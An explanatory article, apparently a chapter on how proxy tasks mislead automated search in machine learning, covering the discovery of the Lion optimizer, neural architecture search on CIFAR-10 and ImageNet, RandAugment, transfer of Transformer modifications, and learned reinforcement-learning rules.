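The image proxy task was to train a three-layer vision transformer (ViT, a network that treats a picture as a sequence of patches) on a tenth of ImageNet for 30,000 steps. The language proxy task was to train a two-layer model on LM1B, a collection of news sentences, for 20,000 steps. Each run took less than 20 minutes on one TPU v2 chip. These runs have at least ten times as many steps as Celo2's, so the bias towards small updates should be weaker.

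One search ran on 100 chips for about 72 hours and generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but it had to run only 20,000 to 30,000 of them. The team ran five searches from AdamW and then another round from the best program found, for a total of about 3,000 TPU v2 days. VeLO took about 40 times as much chip time. The target tasks could be more than 10,000 times larger than the proxy tasks and take days on 512 newer chips.

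### When proxy scores rise and real scores fall

Chen and colleagues also tested programs from the search on a task about 500 times larger to see whether progress on the proxy carried over, a step they call *meta-validation*. In one run, the score on the larger task peaked 15% of the way through the search and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising. In another run, the score on the larger task reached a higher peak and began to decline only about 90% of the way through.

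The team measured this turning point in 50 runs. Half turned early, and the rest formed a long tail of later turning points. When the team grouped the runs by turning point, the runs' best scores on the larger task were better, on average, in the groups that turned later.

This is partly expected, since a run that turns at 90% has had six times as long to improve on the larger task as one that turns at 15%. But the runs varied widely even though they all started from AdamW and used the same method, so chance mutations decided whether a run found improvements that carried over or ones that worked only on the proxy. The proxy score rises in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them. Running several separate searches and comparing their results on a larger task is therefore a better use of compute than running one very long search.

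The decline also fits the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which the old correlation no longer holds. It rules out the mild form from the first section, in which the score on the larger task would have kept rising, but more slowly.

### Funnel selection

Testing every program on the larger task would take far too much compute. If a task 500 times larger takes 500 times the compute, about 50 tests on it would use as much as all the proxy runs in one search. Chen and colleagues used a *funnel* instead. Programs that scored well on the proxy went on to a task 10 times larger, and only those that beat the baseline there went on to a task 100 times larger.

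Suppose 100 programs enter the funnel and ten pass the first stage. The first stage uses as much compute as 1,000 proxy runs, and the second uses the same amount. Testing all 100 programs on the largest task would use as much as 10,000 proxy runs. The funnel reserves most of the compute-heavy tests for the few candidates whose order matters, which are also the ones the proxy ranks least reliably. However, it misses any optimizer that does badly on the proxy but well on the target, because such a program never enters the funnel.

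Because the team selected programs by their scores on these larger tasks, only the final target tasks can test for transfer.

### From the discovered program to Lion

The winning program had 21 statements. Eight of them had no effect on the output, such as one that computed `v - v` and never used the result. The computer removed these automatically. After some rearranging, 12 statements remained:

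| Statement | What happens to it in Lion |
|---|---|
| `g = clip(g, lr)` | Dropped: no loss of quality without it |
| `g = arcsin(g)` | Dropped for the same reason |
| `m = interp(g, v, 0.9)` | Kept: mixes the gradient with the stored average |
| `m2 = m * m` | Becomes part of the sign |
| `v = interp(g, m, 1.109)` | Rewritten as an ordinary running average |
| `abs_m = sqrt(m2)` | Becomes part of the sign |
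| `update = m / abs_m` | Becomes part of the sign |
| `wd = w * 0.4602` | Kept as weight decay, with λ set by the user |
| `update = update + wd` | Kept |
| `lr = lr * 0.0002` | Kept as the learning rate, set by the user |
| `m = cosh(update)` | Dropped: the next step overwrites `m` before using it |
| `update = update * lr` | Kept |

The sign comes from three statements that square `m`, take the root and divide:

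$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2}} = \frac{m}{|m|} = \text{sign}(m).$$

The result is +1 or −1 for every weight. AdamW's divisor averages over many steps, whereas this one cancels all information about size.

This also helps explain why the first two statements matter so little. `clip` shrinks the whole gradient if its length exceeds `lr`. Shrinking every gradient by the same factor wouldn't change the sign, so clipping matters only when the factor varies between steps. After clipping, the gradient's entries are typically tiny, and arcsin barely changes tiny numbers.

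The two `interp` statements take a little more algebra. Let $a = 0.9$ and $b = 1.109$. The first gives $m = (1-a)g + a v$. Substituting this into the second gives

$$v_{\text{new}} = (1-b)\,g + b\,m = (1-ab)\,g + ab\,v.$$

This is an ordinary running average with factor $ab$. The program therefore doesn't need `m` from one step to the next and can store a single array. If we rename that array $m$, as Chen and colleagues do, Lion is

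$$c_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t,$$

$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\,\big(\text{sign}(c_t) + \lambda\, w_{t-1}\big),$$

$$m_t = \beta_2 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t,$$

with defaults $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.99$.

The second default, 0.99, differs slightly from the value the search found. With the constants in the raw program, $ab$ is about 0.998, so the average covers roughly the last 560 steps. Chen and colleagues rounded $b$ to 1.1, which lowers $ab$ to 0.99 and shortens the average to about 100 steps.

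Lion uses two different $\beta$s, so its momentum retains past gradients for a long time while each update still responds to the newest one. The current gradient has a weight of 0.1 in the update, ten times what it would have in a plain average with factor 0.99. Apart from weight decay, every parameter moves by exactly $\eta$ at every step. These updates are larger overall than AdamW's, so Lion needs a learning rate that is typically three to ten times smaller and a correspondingly larger $\lambda$.

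### Results on the target tasks

Chen and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for both Lion and the baseline. The baseline is AdamW, except for BASIC-L (a large model trained on pairs of images and text) and the 7.5-billion-weight language model, which used Adafactor, a relative of Adam that needs less memory. The scores are accuracies in percent unless stated otherwise:

| Task | Baseline | Lion |
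|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 75.48 | 77.44 |
| The same, with strong augmentation | 80.12 | 80.77 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.34 | 76.45 |
| ImageNet, ViT-L/16 pretrained on 300 million images | 87.72 | 88.50 |
| ImageNet without training on its labels, BASIC-L | 85.7 | 88.3 |
| Generating 256-pixel images (FID, lower is better) | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| 7.5-billion-weight language model, 21 understanding tasks | 61.3 | 61.7 |
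| The same model, three question-answering tasks | 24.1 | 24.7 |

FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones. In that experiment, Lion matched AdamW's final FID in 2.3 times fewer steps. In pretraining on the 300 million images, it used a third to a fifth of the compute to reach the accuracy of a larger model trained with AdamW.

Lion's gain on ViT-B/16 fell from 1.96 points to 0.65 with strong augmentation, which distorts and mixes the training images so that the model never sees quite the same one twice. On the smaller ViT-S/16, the gain barely changed, from 0.58 to 0.57. ResNet-50, an older kind of network, gained almost nothing.

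Lion's advantage over AdamW depends heavily on batch size. The best batch size for ViT-B/16 was 256 images with AdamW and 4,096 with Lion, and at 32,000 Lion led by 2.5 points. Chen and colleagues expect no advantage at batch sizes below 64. Lion probably benefits from larger batches because a weight whose true gradient is close to zero still moves by the full $\eta$ in a direction determined by noise, and larger batches reduce that noise. Both proxy tasks used a batch size of 64, so the search can't have selected Lion for its strength at large batches.

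The language results depend on scale. In models of up to 731 million weights, trained on Wikipedia text or books, Lion reached AdamW's loss 1.5 to 2 times as fast. But in the largest runs, with 1.1 to 7.5 billion weights and 300 billion tokens, Chen and colleagues found no difference in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) at any point in training. The benchmark scores in the table slightly favour Lion, but Chen and colleagues consider perplexity arguably more reliable. Lion also brought no clear improvement to a text-to-image model.

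Chen and colleagues point out that the tasks where Lion showed no clear gain all have huge, high-quality datasets. Regularization, meaning anything that stops a model from memorizing its training data, may explain part of this. The ViT-B/16 trained with Lion had a higher training loss than the one trained with AdamW (0.75 against 0.61) but did better on new images. Regularization helps when a model trains on the same images 300 times, as this one did, but helps much less with strong augmentation or with text used only once.

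The image proxy would also favor regularization, since it trained models for about 15 passes over a small dataset and scored programs on validation accuracy. When the team cut the proxy's data further, the search tended to find programs with stronger regularization. This can't be the full explanation, though, because Lion also did well on the 300 million images, which the models saw at most 14 times.

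### Independent comparisons

People who invent an optimizer usually know how to tune it better than they know how to tune its rivals. Schlotthauer, Kroos and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget*, suggest that this may explain some of the disagreement about Lion. They tuned each optimizer separately on language models with 50 million weights, then trained models with 2.7 billion. Lion reduced the loss fastest at first and used the fewest GPU hours, but it later fell behind, and AdamW gave the best results on standard benchmarks. They ran each configuration only once. They also used Lion's default $\beta$s, whereas Chen and colleagues had switched to 0.95 and 0.98 for language, so Lion may have been slightly undertuned.

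In Wen and colleagues' comparison of thoroughly tuned optimizers, Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes faster. As model size increased, Lion did worse relative to AdamW, and the best optimizers' lead over AdamW also shrank.

*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* confirms that batch size matters for Lion. On models with 124 million weights, Lion improved greatly when the batch grew from 16,000 tokens to 131,000, and with a longer warm-up it overtook AdamW. On models with 720 million weights, it fell behind AdamW again despite batches of a million tokens, so large batches are not enough to keep Lion competitive as models grow.

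Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, retuned five optimizers at every batch size from 128,000 to 2 million tokens. The ranking changed with batch size, but Lion never came first. The winners, SOAP and Shampoo, use the matrix structure of the weights. The search that found Lion could not have found optimizers of this kind because its search space lacked the functions needed to build them.

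Diffusion models, which learn to restore corrupted data, were one of Lion's successes in the original paper. Bolatov, Shulgin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizers for Diffusion Models*, gave seven optimizers the same search procedure on four such tasks, then trained each winner with three random seeds. Lower is better throughout:

| Task | AdamW | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text (bits per character) | 1.815 | 1.851 |
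| Small molecules (perplexity) | 2.072 | 2.068 |
| LM1B news sentences (perplexity) | 68.2 | diverged in two of three runs |
| Faces at 64 pixels (FID) | 6.88 | 11.52 |

Lion's language proxy also used the LM1B dataset, but it trained an ordinary language model. Bolatov and colleagues chose the settings using runs a fifth as long as the final ones, so they might have missed instability that appears only late in training. The other six optimizers were tuned the same way and did not diverge, so Lion seems more sensitive to these settings.

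*PowerStep* (2026), which introduces another memory-saving optimizer, also reports that Lion becomes unstable at learning rates where AdamW is stable. At the lower rate recommended for Lion, it performed almost as well as AdamW on models of up to eight billion weights.

On language models, then, Lion's main advantage is that it uses less memory. It stores one array fewer than AdamW, which *Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026) still treats as the standard. The survey puts each array at about 4 gigabytes per billion weights in full precision. None of these comparisons repeats the ImageNet experiments, where Lion's advantage was largest, so the evidence for that advantage comes from the original paper.

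### Search, selection and editing

People knew much of Lion before the search began. Optimizers that use only the sign of the gradient date back to at least 1993, and signSGD, from 2018, has a version with momentum. The new part is having separate $\beta$s for the update and for the stored average. Chen and colleagues tested what this adds by training the same networks with a sign rule that has only one $\beta$, set to either 0.9 or 0.99:

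| ImageNet accuracy, strong augmentation | ViT-S/16 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign rule with one β (better of two) | 78.23 | 79.90 |
| AdamW | 78.89 | 80.12 |
| Lion | 79.46 | 80.77 |

The second $\beta$ adds about a point, enough to move the optimizer from worse than AdamW to better. This is the best evidence that the search itself contributed something useful. A person could easily have thought of using a second $\beta$, but would be unlikely to have written it as an `interp` with a constant above 1.

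The contribution of the larger tasks is harder to measure, because Chen and colleagues don't compare Lion on the targets with the program that scored highest on the proxy. The meta-overfitting curves suggest that selecting programs on the larger tasks mattered a great deal. In one run, results on the larger task began to worsen 15% of the way through the search, and the program with the best proxy score at the end did worse on that task than one from much earlier. PowerSign and AddSign, two optimizers from an automatic search in 2017, scored 1.2 to 1.6 points below AdamW on the two networks in the table. But that search couldn't change how momentum works, so its failure may have had more to do with its search space than with how it selected programs.

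Chen and colleagues simplified the program partly because they expected simpler programs to generalize better. Their only evidence is that quality didn't drop, which shows that the removed statements were unnecessary, not that they would have hurt generalization. `clip` may have hurt it, because it ties the permitted size of the gradient to the learning-rate schedule, so a new schedule would also change how much each past gradient counts.

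The most important edit was probably to let users set the constants. The search had produced one learning rate and one weight decay for the proxy tasks. On the target tasks, Chen and colleagues used learning rates for Lion from 0.000003 to 0.003 and, where they used weight decay, values of $\lambda$ from 0.005 to 10. As with Celo2, the form of the update came from small tasks, but people had to retune the step size for each large one.

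## Architectures searched on CIFAR-10 and used on ImageNet

Unlike Lion's search, which changed how a network trains, *neural architecture search* changes the network's architecture, meaning which operations it applies to its input and how they connect. Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018), in *Neural Architecture Search*, divide the method into a search space, a strategy for picking the next candidate, and a way to estimate how good each candidate is.

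Most of the compute goes into the estimates. According to *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019), fully training one candidate on CIFAR-10 takes about four hours on a GPU, so 20,000 candidates would take nine years. Searches therefore combine several shortcuts. They use CIFAR-10 in place of ImageNet, which has 1.2 million larger images in 1,000 classes, and they give candidates fewer layers than the final network. They also either stop training early or *share weights*. Stopping early cut the average to 19 minutes per candidate in Li and Talwalkar's experiments. Searches that share weights train one large network that contains every candidate, then score each candidate by switching on only its part. That took about 50 seconds per candidate.

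### NASNet: a cell found on small pictures

In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) searched for a *cell*, a small block of operations stacked many times to build a network. The cell's layout doesn't depend on the size of the picture or the depth of the network, so a cell found on 32-pixel pictures also works in a deep network for 331-pixel ones. The search produces two kinds of cell, a normal cell that keeps the picture's height and width and a reduction cell that halves them.

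A controller, itself a small LSTM, builds each cell in five rounds. In every round it picks two inputs from those available, one of 13 operations for each (mostly convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights across the picture), and one of two ways to combine the results. The first round has two possible inputs and each later round has one more, so the number of possible sequences is

$$\prod_{k=2}^{6} \left(k^2 \cdot 13^2 \cdot 2\right) \approx 2 \times 10^{18}$$

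for each kind of cell. The controller's score is the candidate's accuracy on 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures after 20 epochs (passes through the training data), in a shallow network with two normal cells per stack. Training then makes the choices behind high-scoring cells more likely.

After the search had tried 20,000 candidates, the team trained the best 250 to convergence on CIFAR-10 and kept the top performer, NASNet-A. This resembles the funnel in the Lion project, except that the second stage trained candidates for longer on the same dataset. The search used 500 GPUs for four days, or 2,000 GPU-days.

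For ImageNet, the team kept the layout of the cells, stacked up to seven normal cells between reductions, and trained all weights from scratch:

| Network | Multiply-adds per picture | ImageNet accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 0.57 billion | 70.6 |
| ShuffleNet | 0.52 billion | 70.9 |
| NASNet-A, small | 0.56 billion | 74.0 |
| DPN-131 | 32.0 billion | 81.5 |
| SENet | 42.3 billion | 82.7 |
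| NASNet-A, large | 23.8 billion | 82.7 |

On ImageNet, the large version of NASNet-A beat the best published hand-designed network, DPN-131, by 1.2 percentage points in top-1 accuracy. It also matched the then-unpublished SENet while using little more than half as many operations. Its lead over the previous record on CIFAR-10 was only 0.16 points, so the advantage clearly carried over to larger images.

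It is less clear how much of that advantage came from the search. The rival networks had their own training recipes, and Zoph and colleagues had developed a new regularization method that suited NASNets. They compared the controller with random search only on the proxy, where the controller's best cell was more than one percentage point more accurate after 20 epochs. They didn't train a randomly chosen cell on ImageNet. Among the runners-up, NASNet-C had a lower error than NASNet-B on CIFAR-10 (3.59% against 3.73%) but was slightly less accurate on ImageNet (72.5% against 72.8%).

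### A good correlation and the wrong winner

Researchers usually measure such changes in order with Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$. Take every pair of architectures, and let $C$ be the number of pairs that the proxy and full training put in the same order and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders. For $n$ architectures without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. The share of pairs in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$.

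Here are five architectures with invented accuracies:

| Architecture | Proxy accuracy | Proxy rank | Full accuracy | Full rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88.1 | 2 | 97.4 | 1 |
| B | 87.6 | 3 | 97.2 | 2 |
| C | 88.9 | 1 | 97.0 | 3 |
| D | 86.2 | 4 | 96.7 | 4 |
| E | 84.0 | 5 | 96.1 | 5 |

The proxy gets two of the ten pairs wrong because it puts C above both A and B, so $\tau = (8-2)/10 = 0.6$. It orders 80% of pairs correctly, the same share as Magnusson and colleagues' small language models. But a search that uses this proxy picks C, the third-best architecture. If the proxy had ranked them A, B, E, C, D, $\tau$ would still be 0.6, but the search would have picked the best one. Kendall's $\tau$ counts a mistake near the bottom of the ranking as heavily as one at the top, whereas the search uses only the top.

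Li and Talwalkar trained four cells from separate searches and found that their ranking changed with longer training. The cell with the lowest error after 100 epochs, 7.51%, had the highest after 600, 3.05%. The cell that was third after 100 epochs was first after 600, at 2.77%. The rank correlation $\tau$ between the two rankings is −0.33, though four cells are too few to say much about early stopping in general.

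### Random search as a baseline

Those four cells came from DARTS, a much cheaper method from 2018. On each connection in the cell, DARTS doesn't choose one operation $o_i$ but applies all of them and mixes the results:

$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_i p_i\, o_i(x), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{\alpha_i}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha_j}}.$$

Gradient descent adjusts the numbers $\alpha_i$ along with the network's weights, and at the end DARTS keeps the operation with the largest share. The whole process takes about five GPU-days.

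Li and Talwalkar asked how much better this was than trying architectures at random. They used DARTS's own search space and final training recipe, and gave random search a similar amount of compute. In one version, every random candidate trained for one epoch, the best quarter continued for four times as long, and so on up to 300 epochs. In the other version, random candidates shared weights. The errors on CIFAR-10 were:

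| Method | GPU-days | Average error, % |
|---|---|---|
| Random search, as reported in the DARTS paper | 4 | 3.29 |
| Random search with early stopping | 9 | 3.03 |
| Random search with shared weights | 9.7 | 2.85 |
| DARTS, rerun | 10 | 2.78 |

The original baseline tried 24 random architectures, and the version with early stopping tried over 700, which halved DARTS's lead. On Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text, random search with shared weights reached a perplexity of 55.5 and DARTS reached 55.9. A second run of the same random method reached only 56.5, so one run of each isn't enough to tell which is better. Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 papers from major conferences that introduced new search methods and couldn't exactly reproduce any of them.

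*Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (Yu, Sciuto and colleagues, 2019) uses an even weaker baseline, a single randomly drawn architecture with no search, and repeats the comparison with ten random seeds. On CIFAR-10 the random architectures averaged 96.48% accuracy, compared with 96.62% for DARTS, 96.76% for ENAS and 96.86% for NAO. On Penn Treebank the random architectures had a perplexity of 60.1, while the three methods ranged from 59.9 to 62.0. The gains from ENAS and NAO on CIFAR-10 are under 0.4 points but statistically significant, with p-values of 0.01 or less in the paper's own tests, so its conclusion that none of the methods significantly beats random sampling is too strong for those two results.

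These gains are small partly because the search spaces contain few bad architectures. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, fully trained 214 random architectures from DARTS's space, and all scored between 96.18% and 97.56%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. By the best-of-$N$ arithmetic in the first section, even picking the best of a thousand candidates with a perfect proxy would gain only about 0.75 points over the average. Changing the training recipe moved accuracy by more than three points. Yang and colleagues also ran eight search methods on five image datasets, and in 13 of the 40 cases the searched architectures did worse than random ones from the same space.

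The people who designed these spaces had therefore already done much of the design work, just as Celo2's designers had by fixing the size of its updates. Wider spaces leave more for the search to find. *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (Bender, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested progressively larger spaces on ImageNet and on COCO, an object-detection dataset. The advantage of efficient search over random search depended on the problem, but it was substantial on some large, realistic tasks.

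### What shared weights do to the ranking

When candidate architectures share weights, each batch of data typically trains one randomly chosen candidate, and the next batch trains another that uses many of the same weights. The resulting weights are a compromise among the candidates, so a candidate's score depends partly on how well they suit it.

Yu and colleagues measured how well weight sharing ranks architectures in search spaces where they knew every architecture's real performance. They trained all 32 text-processing cells in a small space separately, ten times each, then ranked the same cells with shared weights. The $\tau$ between the two rankings averaged −0.004 over ten runs. For images they used NASBench-101, a public table of results for 423,624 architectures, and $\tau$ was 0.195. If the scores are jointly normal, that corresponds to an ordinary correlation of $r = \sin(\pi\tau/2)$,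 or about 0.3, the same as for the poor proxy in the first section.

Random variation between training runs explains only part of this. *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) trained 64 architectures separately, without sharing weights, and repeated the procedure. The resulting rankings agreed at $\tau = 0.71$. Rankings from shared weights can change more than that within a fraction of an epoch. *Fitting the Search Space of Weight-sharing NAS with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020) ranked 10,000 candidates after 150 epochs of shared training and again about a tenth of an epoch later. The two rankings had a $\tau$ of 0.547, so nearly a quarter of all pairs had swapped order.

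Yu and colleagues then ran ENAS and NAO on NASBench-101 with the real accuracies as feedback. "Chance of beating random" is the probability of doing better than random picks on the same budget:

| Method | Feedback | Mean accuracy, % | Chance of beating random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENAS | shared weights | 91.83 | 0.07 |
| ENAS | real accuracies | 93.54 | 0.90 |
| NAO | shared weights | 92.59 | 0.62 |
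| NAO | real accuracies | 93.08 | 0.92 |

Both search strategies worked well once they had accurate scores, so the proxy had been the main problem.

Random search with shared weights probably did so well in Li and Talwalkar's experiments because of a second selection stage. Li and Talwalkar used shared weights to pick one cell in each of four trials, and after full training these cells had an average error of 3.03%, no better than random search with early stopping. They then kept the best of the four, which averaged 2.85% over ten further runs.

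### Searching with 8 cells, building with 20

DARTS has to hold every operation in memory at once, so it searches with a network of eight cells and then builds the final network from 20. Yang and colleagues tested whether this mismatch matters by training 32 random architectures at both depths. The rank correlation between the two depths was $\tau = 0.54$, and some architectures moved by up to 18 places. They take this as evidence of a "depth gap".

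Their other results make that doubtful. When they trained 32 architectures twice at the same depth, changing only the random seed, $\tau$ between the two rankings was 0.48. Changing the depth altered the ranking no more than changing the seed did. A convincing test would average several seeds at each depth before comparing the rankings.

Some indirect evidence suggests that depth matters. *Progressive Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) introduced a version of DARTS that adds cells in stages, dropping weak operations along the way, until the search network is nearly as deep as the final one. Of the eight methods that Yang and colleagues tested, it was the only one to beat random architectures on all five datasets, by 0.2% to 1.2%. However, it also changes how the search narrows down the operations.

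Li and Talwalkar removed a similar mismatch on Penn Treebank, where the search network was narrower than the final one. Searching at full width gave an average perplexity of 64.7 in one set of four trials and 65.4 in another, compared with 65.1 at the smaller width. On this evidence, the mismatch in size did less harm than weight sharing did.

### Scores for untrained networks

*Zero-cost proxies* skip training altogether. *pTNAS* (2024) describes them as statistics of a freshly initialized network, computed from a small batch of data. The best-known example comes from *Neural Architecture Search without Training*. For any given picture, each of the network's rectified linear units is either on or off, so every picture produces a binary code. If two pictures have nearly the same code, the network will find it hard to tell them apart. With $N$ units and $d_{ij}$ differences between the codes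 of pictures $i$ and $j$, the score is

$$\log \left|\det K\right|, \qquad K_{ij} = N - d_{ij}.$$

For two pictures, the determinant is $N^2 - (N-d)^2 = d(2N-d)$. It is zero when the codes are identical and grows as they become more different.

An even simpler approach is to count a network's weights or operations, and a zero-cost score is useful only if it ranks architectures better than the count does. This baseline can be strong. For the 11 larger ImageNet networks that Zoph and colleagues compare, ranking by multiply-adds alone gives a $\tau$ of 0.73 with accuracy, because the networks range from 2 billion operations to 42 billion. For their six mobile-sized networks, most of which need about half a billion operations, the same ranking gives a $\tau$ of −0.47.

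A zero-cost score could therefore correlate well with accuracy across a wide range of sizes merely because it tracks size. Comparing architectures of equal size is a more informative test, since a designer usually has to find the best architecture within a fixed size limit.

### RandAugment: a proxy with the wrong optimum

All the proxies so far were noisy or indirect. With data augmentation, such as rotating the training pictures or changing their contrast, a small proxy also errs consistently in one direction. AutoAugment (2018) used small models and reduced datasets to search among about $10^{32}$ combinations of distortions, probabilities and strengths, then applied the winning policy to large models and datasets.

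In *RandAugment*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2019) tested whether the best distortion strength depends on the size of the task. They trained networks of seven widths on CIFAR-10 at various distortion strengths, averaging 20 runs per setting. Wider networks did best with stronger distortion. They then trained one network on subsets of different sizes, and the best strength also rose with the amount of data. This is surprising, since small datasets usually need more regularization. Cubuk and colleagues suggest that strong distortion leaves too little signal when there are few pictures.

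A search on a small model with little data will therefore choose distortions that are too weak for a large model with a lot of data. More seeds or a longer search wouldn't help, because they would only locate the proxy's optimum more precisely. Short-horizon bias in learned optimizers is a similar problem, in which the proxy favours learning rates that are too small.

RandAugment replaces the search with two numbers, how many distortions to apply to each picture and how strong to make them. It draws the distortions at random from a list of 14. Two numbers are few enough to tune on the target task itself. The ImageNet accuracies, in percent, were:

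| Network | Standard augmentation | AutoAugment | RandAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.3 | 77.6 | 77.6 |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 83.2 | 83.3 | 83.9 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.0 | 84.4 | 85.0 |

AutoAugment's policy transferred very well to the smallest network, but on the two larger ones it produced less than half the gain of RandAugment. In object detection, AutoAugment beat RandAugment by 0.2 to 0.3 points, but it used about 15,000 GPU-hours of search and some extra distortions designed for that task.

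Some augmentation methods improve results on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. Cutout, which blanks out part of each picture, lowered NASNet-A's error on CIFAR-10 from 3.41% to 2.65%. That reduction is larger than the difference between NASNet-A and its runners-up. According to Cubuk and colleagues, Cutout doesn't improve results on ImageNet.

### Transformers in other code and at other sizes

Architectures also have to work in other people's code. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Fedus, Narang and colleagues re-implemented dozens of published changes to the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models. They trained each version with about 223 million weights and the same data and settings, then tested it on language understanding, summarization, question answering and translation.

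Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement. Those that did were mainly of three kinds: minor changes, such as a different activation function; changes that added weights or made the model slower; and changes originally developed in the same codebase. The third kind suggests that some published gains depended on details of the code. The Evolved Transformer, which came from an evolutionary search that started with the original Transformer, was among the architectures that generally performed poorly.

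Because identical settings favour the original Transformer, Fedus and colleagues also tried 25 configurations of one variant, the Universal Transformer. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* that 23 of the 25 still underperformed, so tuning doesn't seem to have solved the problem. Fedus and colleagues did find gains from some minor changes, including the SwiGLU activation and RMSNorm, a simpler kind of normalization. Both are now standard in model families such as Llama and Qwen.

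*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) trained ten kinds of architecture at many sizes, from 15 million to 40 billion weights, and found that the best one varied with size even within one codebase.

Zhao and colleagues tested 19 newer changes to the Transformer at 1.2 billion weights, judging them by average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. Two improvements remained statistically significant after they corrected for testing so many changes at once. With one, HybridNorm, training diverged at 3 billion weights for all three random seeds. The other, Softpick, still helped at the larger size but fell from first place to sixth.

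Overall, though, the results at 3 billion weights are more encouraging than the paper's title suggests. Seven promising changes completed training at both sizes, and all seven beat the larger baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Results from the smaller models correctly predicted that these changes would help, but not which would help most. The rank correlation between the two sizes was −0.27, which is indistinguishable from zero for seven items. All seven comparisons share a single run of the larger baseline, so if that run scored low by chance, every change would have looked better than it was.

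The choice of score also mattered. Replacing the usual attention formula with one based on sigmoid functions raised validation loss by only 2.4% but lowered average benchmark accuracy by 16 points. A search that used loss as its proxy would have barely penalized this change.

### Architecture search for language models

Two of these tests involved architectures or parts found by automatic search. The Evolved Transformer, a complete architecture, didn't carry over. The squared ReLU, an activation function from an architecture search called Primer, did somewhat better. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, it gained 0.5 points at 1.2 billion weights, too little to pass their corrected threshold, and 0.9 points at 3 billion. So far, the better evidence is for a small searched part, though its gain is modest.

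Several searches from 2026 are similarly narrow. *DASH* (2026) applies differentiable search, the idea behind DARTS, to *hybrid attention*, which combines standard attention with cheaper variants. The search runs in minutes on one GPU. *Neural Attention Search Linear* (2026) also searches for hybrids, but chooses the type of attention separately for each token. *Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations* (2026) searches more broadly, building architectures from basic operations. This leaves more room for new designs, but also for ones that do well only on the proxy.

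Any of these searches could guard against a misleading proxy by adding a second stage like Lion's funnel. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), which uses language models to help define the search space, fully trains the eight candidates that score best after short training. The best architecture therefore only has to rank in the top eight on the proxy. In the five-architecture example above, fully training the top two would have been enough to find A.

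## Reinforcement learning rules, from grid worlds to unseen games

In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error. An *agent*, such as a program playing a video game, observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r$. Its *policy* $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the *return*, the sum $r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$ of future rewards. The discount $\gamma$, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

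Most hand-made learning rules also train a *value function* $V(s)$, which predicts the return from each state. Suppose the agent predicts a return of 5, then receives a reward of 1 and reaches a state with a predicted return of 6. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a better estimate for the first state is $1 + 0.9 \times 6 = 6.4$. The rule moves $V(s)$ towards 6.4 and makes the action the agent took more likely, because it turned out 1.4 better than expected. A2C, a common baseline, works roughly like this. People wrote the formulas that produce the 6.4 and the 1.4, but a neural network can output such targets instead, and an outer loop can train the network to choose the targets that make agents learn best.

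### Learned Policy Gradient

Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, built such a network, called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG). Besides its policy, each agent outputs a vector $y(s)$ of 30 numbers with no assigned meaning. After every 20 steps of play, an LSTM reads the record backwards, so that the targets for each step can depend on what happened later. Its inputs are the reward, the discount, whether the episode ended, the probability of the chosen action, and $y$ before and after the step. It outputs a number $\hat\pi$ and a target vector $\hat y$, and the agent's weights $\theta$ change by

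$$\Delta\theta \propto \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a|s)\,\hat\pi \;-\; \alpha_y \nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(y(s)\,\|\,\hat y\big).$$

The first term makes the action more likely if $\hat\pi$ is positive, so $\hat\pi$ plays the same role as the 1.4 above. The second term moves $y$ towards $\hat y$. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ.

The LSTM receives the probability of the agent's chosen action, but not the action itself or the observation. The same rule can therefore run on a grid world or a video game, and it has little chance to memorize particular environments. People imposed this restriction to help the rule generalize, as they did with the fixed update size in Celo2.

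The outer loop ran 960 agents in parallel. After every five updates, it measured the return and worked backwards through those updates to compute a *meta-gradient*, which shows how small changes to the LSTM's weights would have raised the return. The search used about 10 billion steps of play and took 24 hours on 16 TPU v2 cores.

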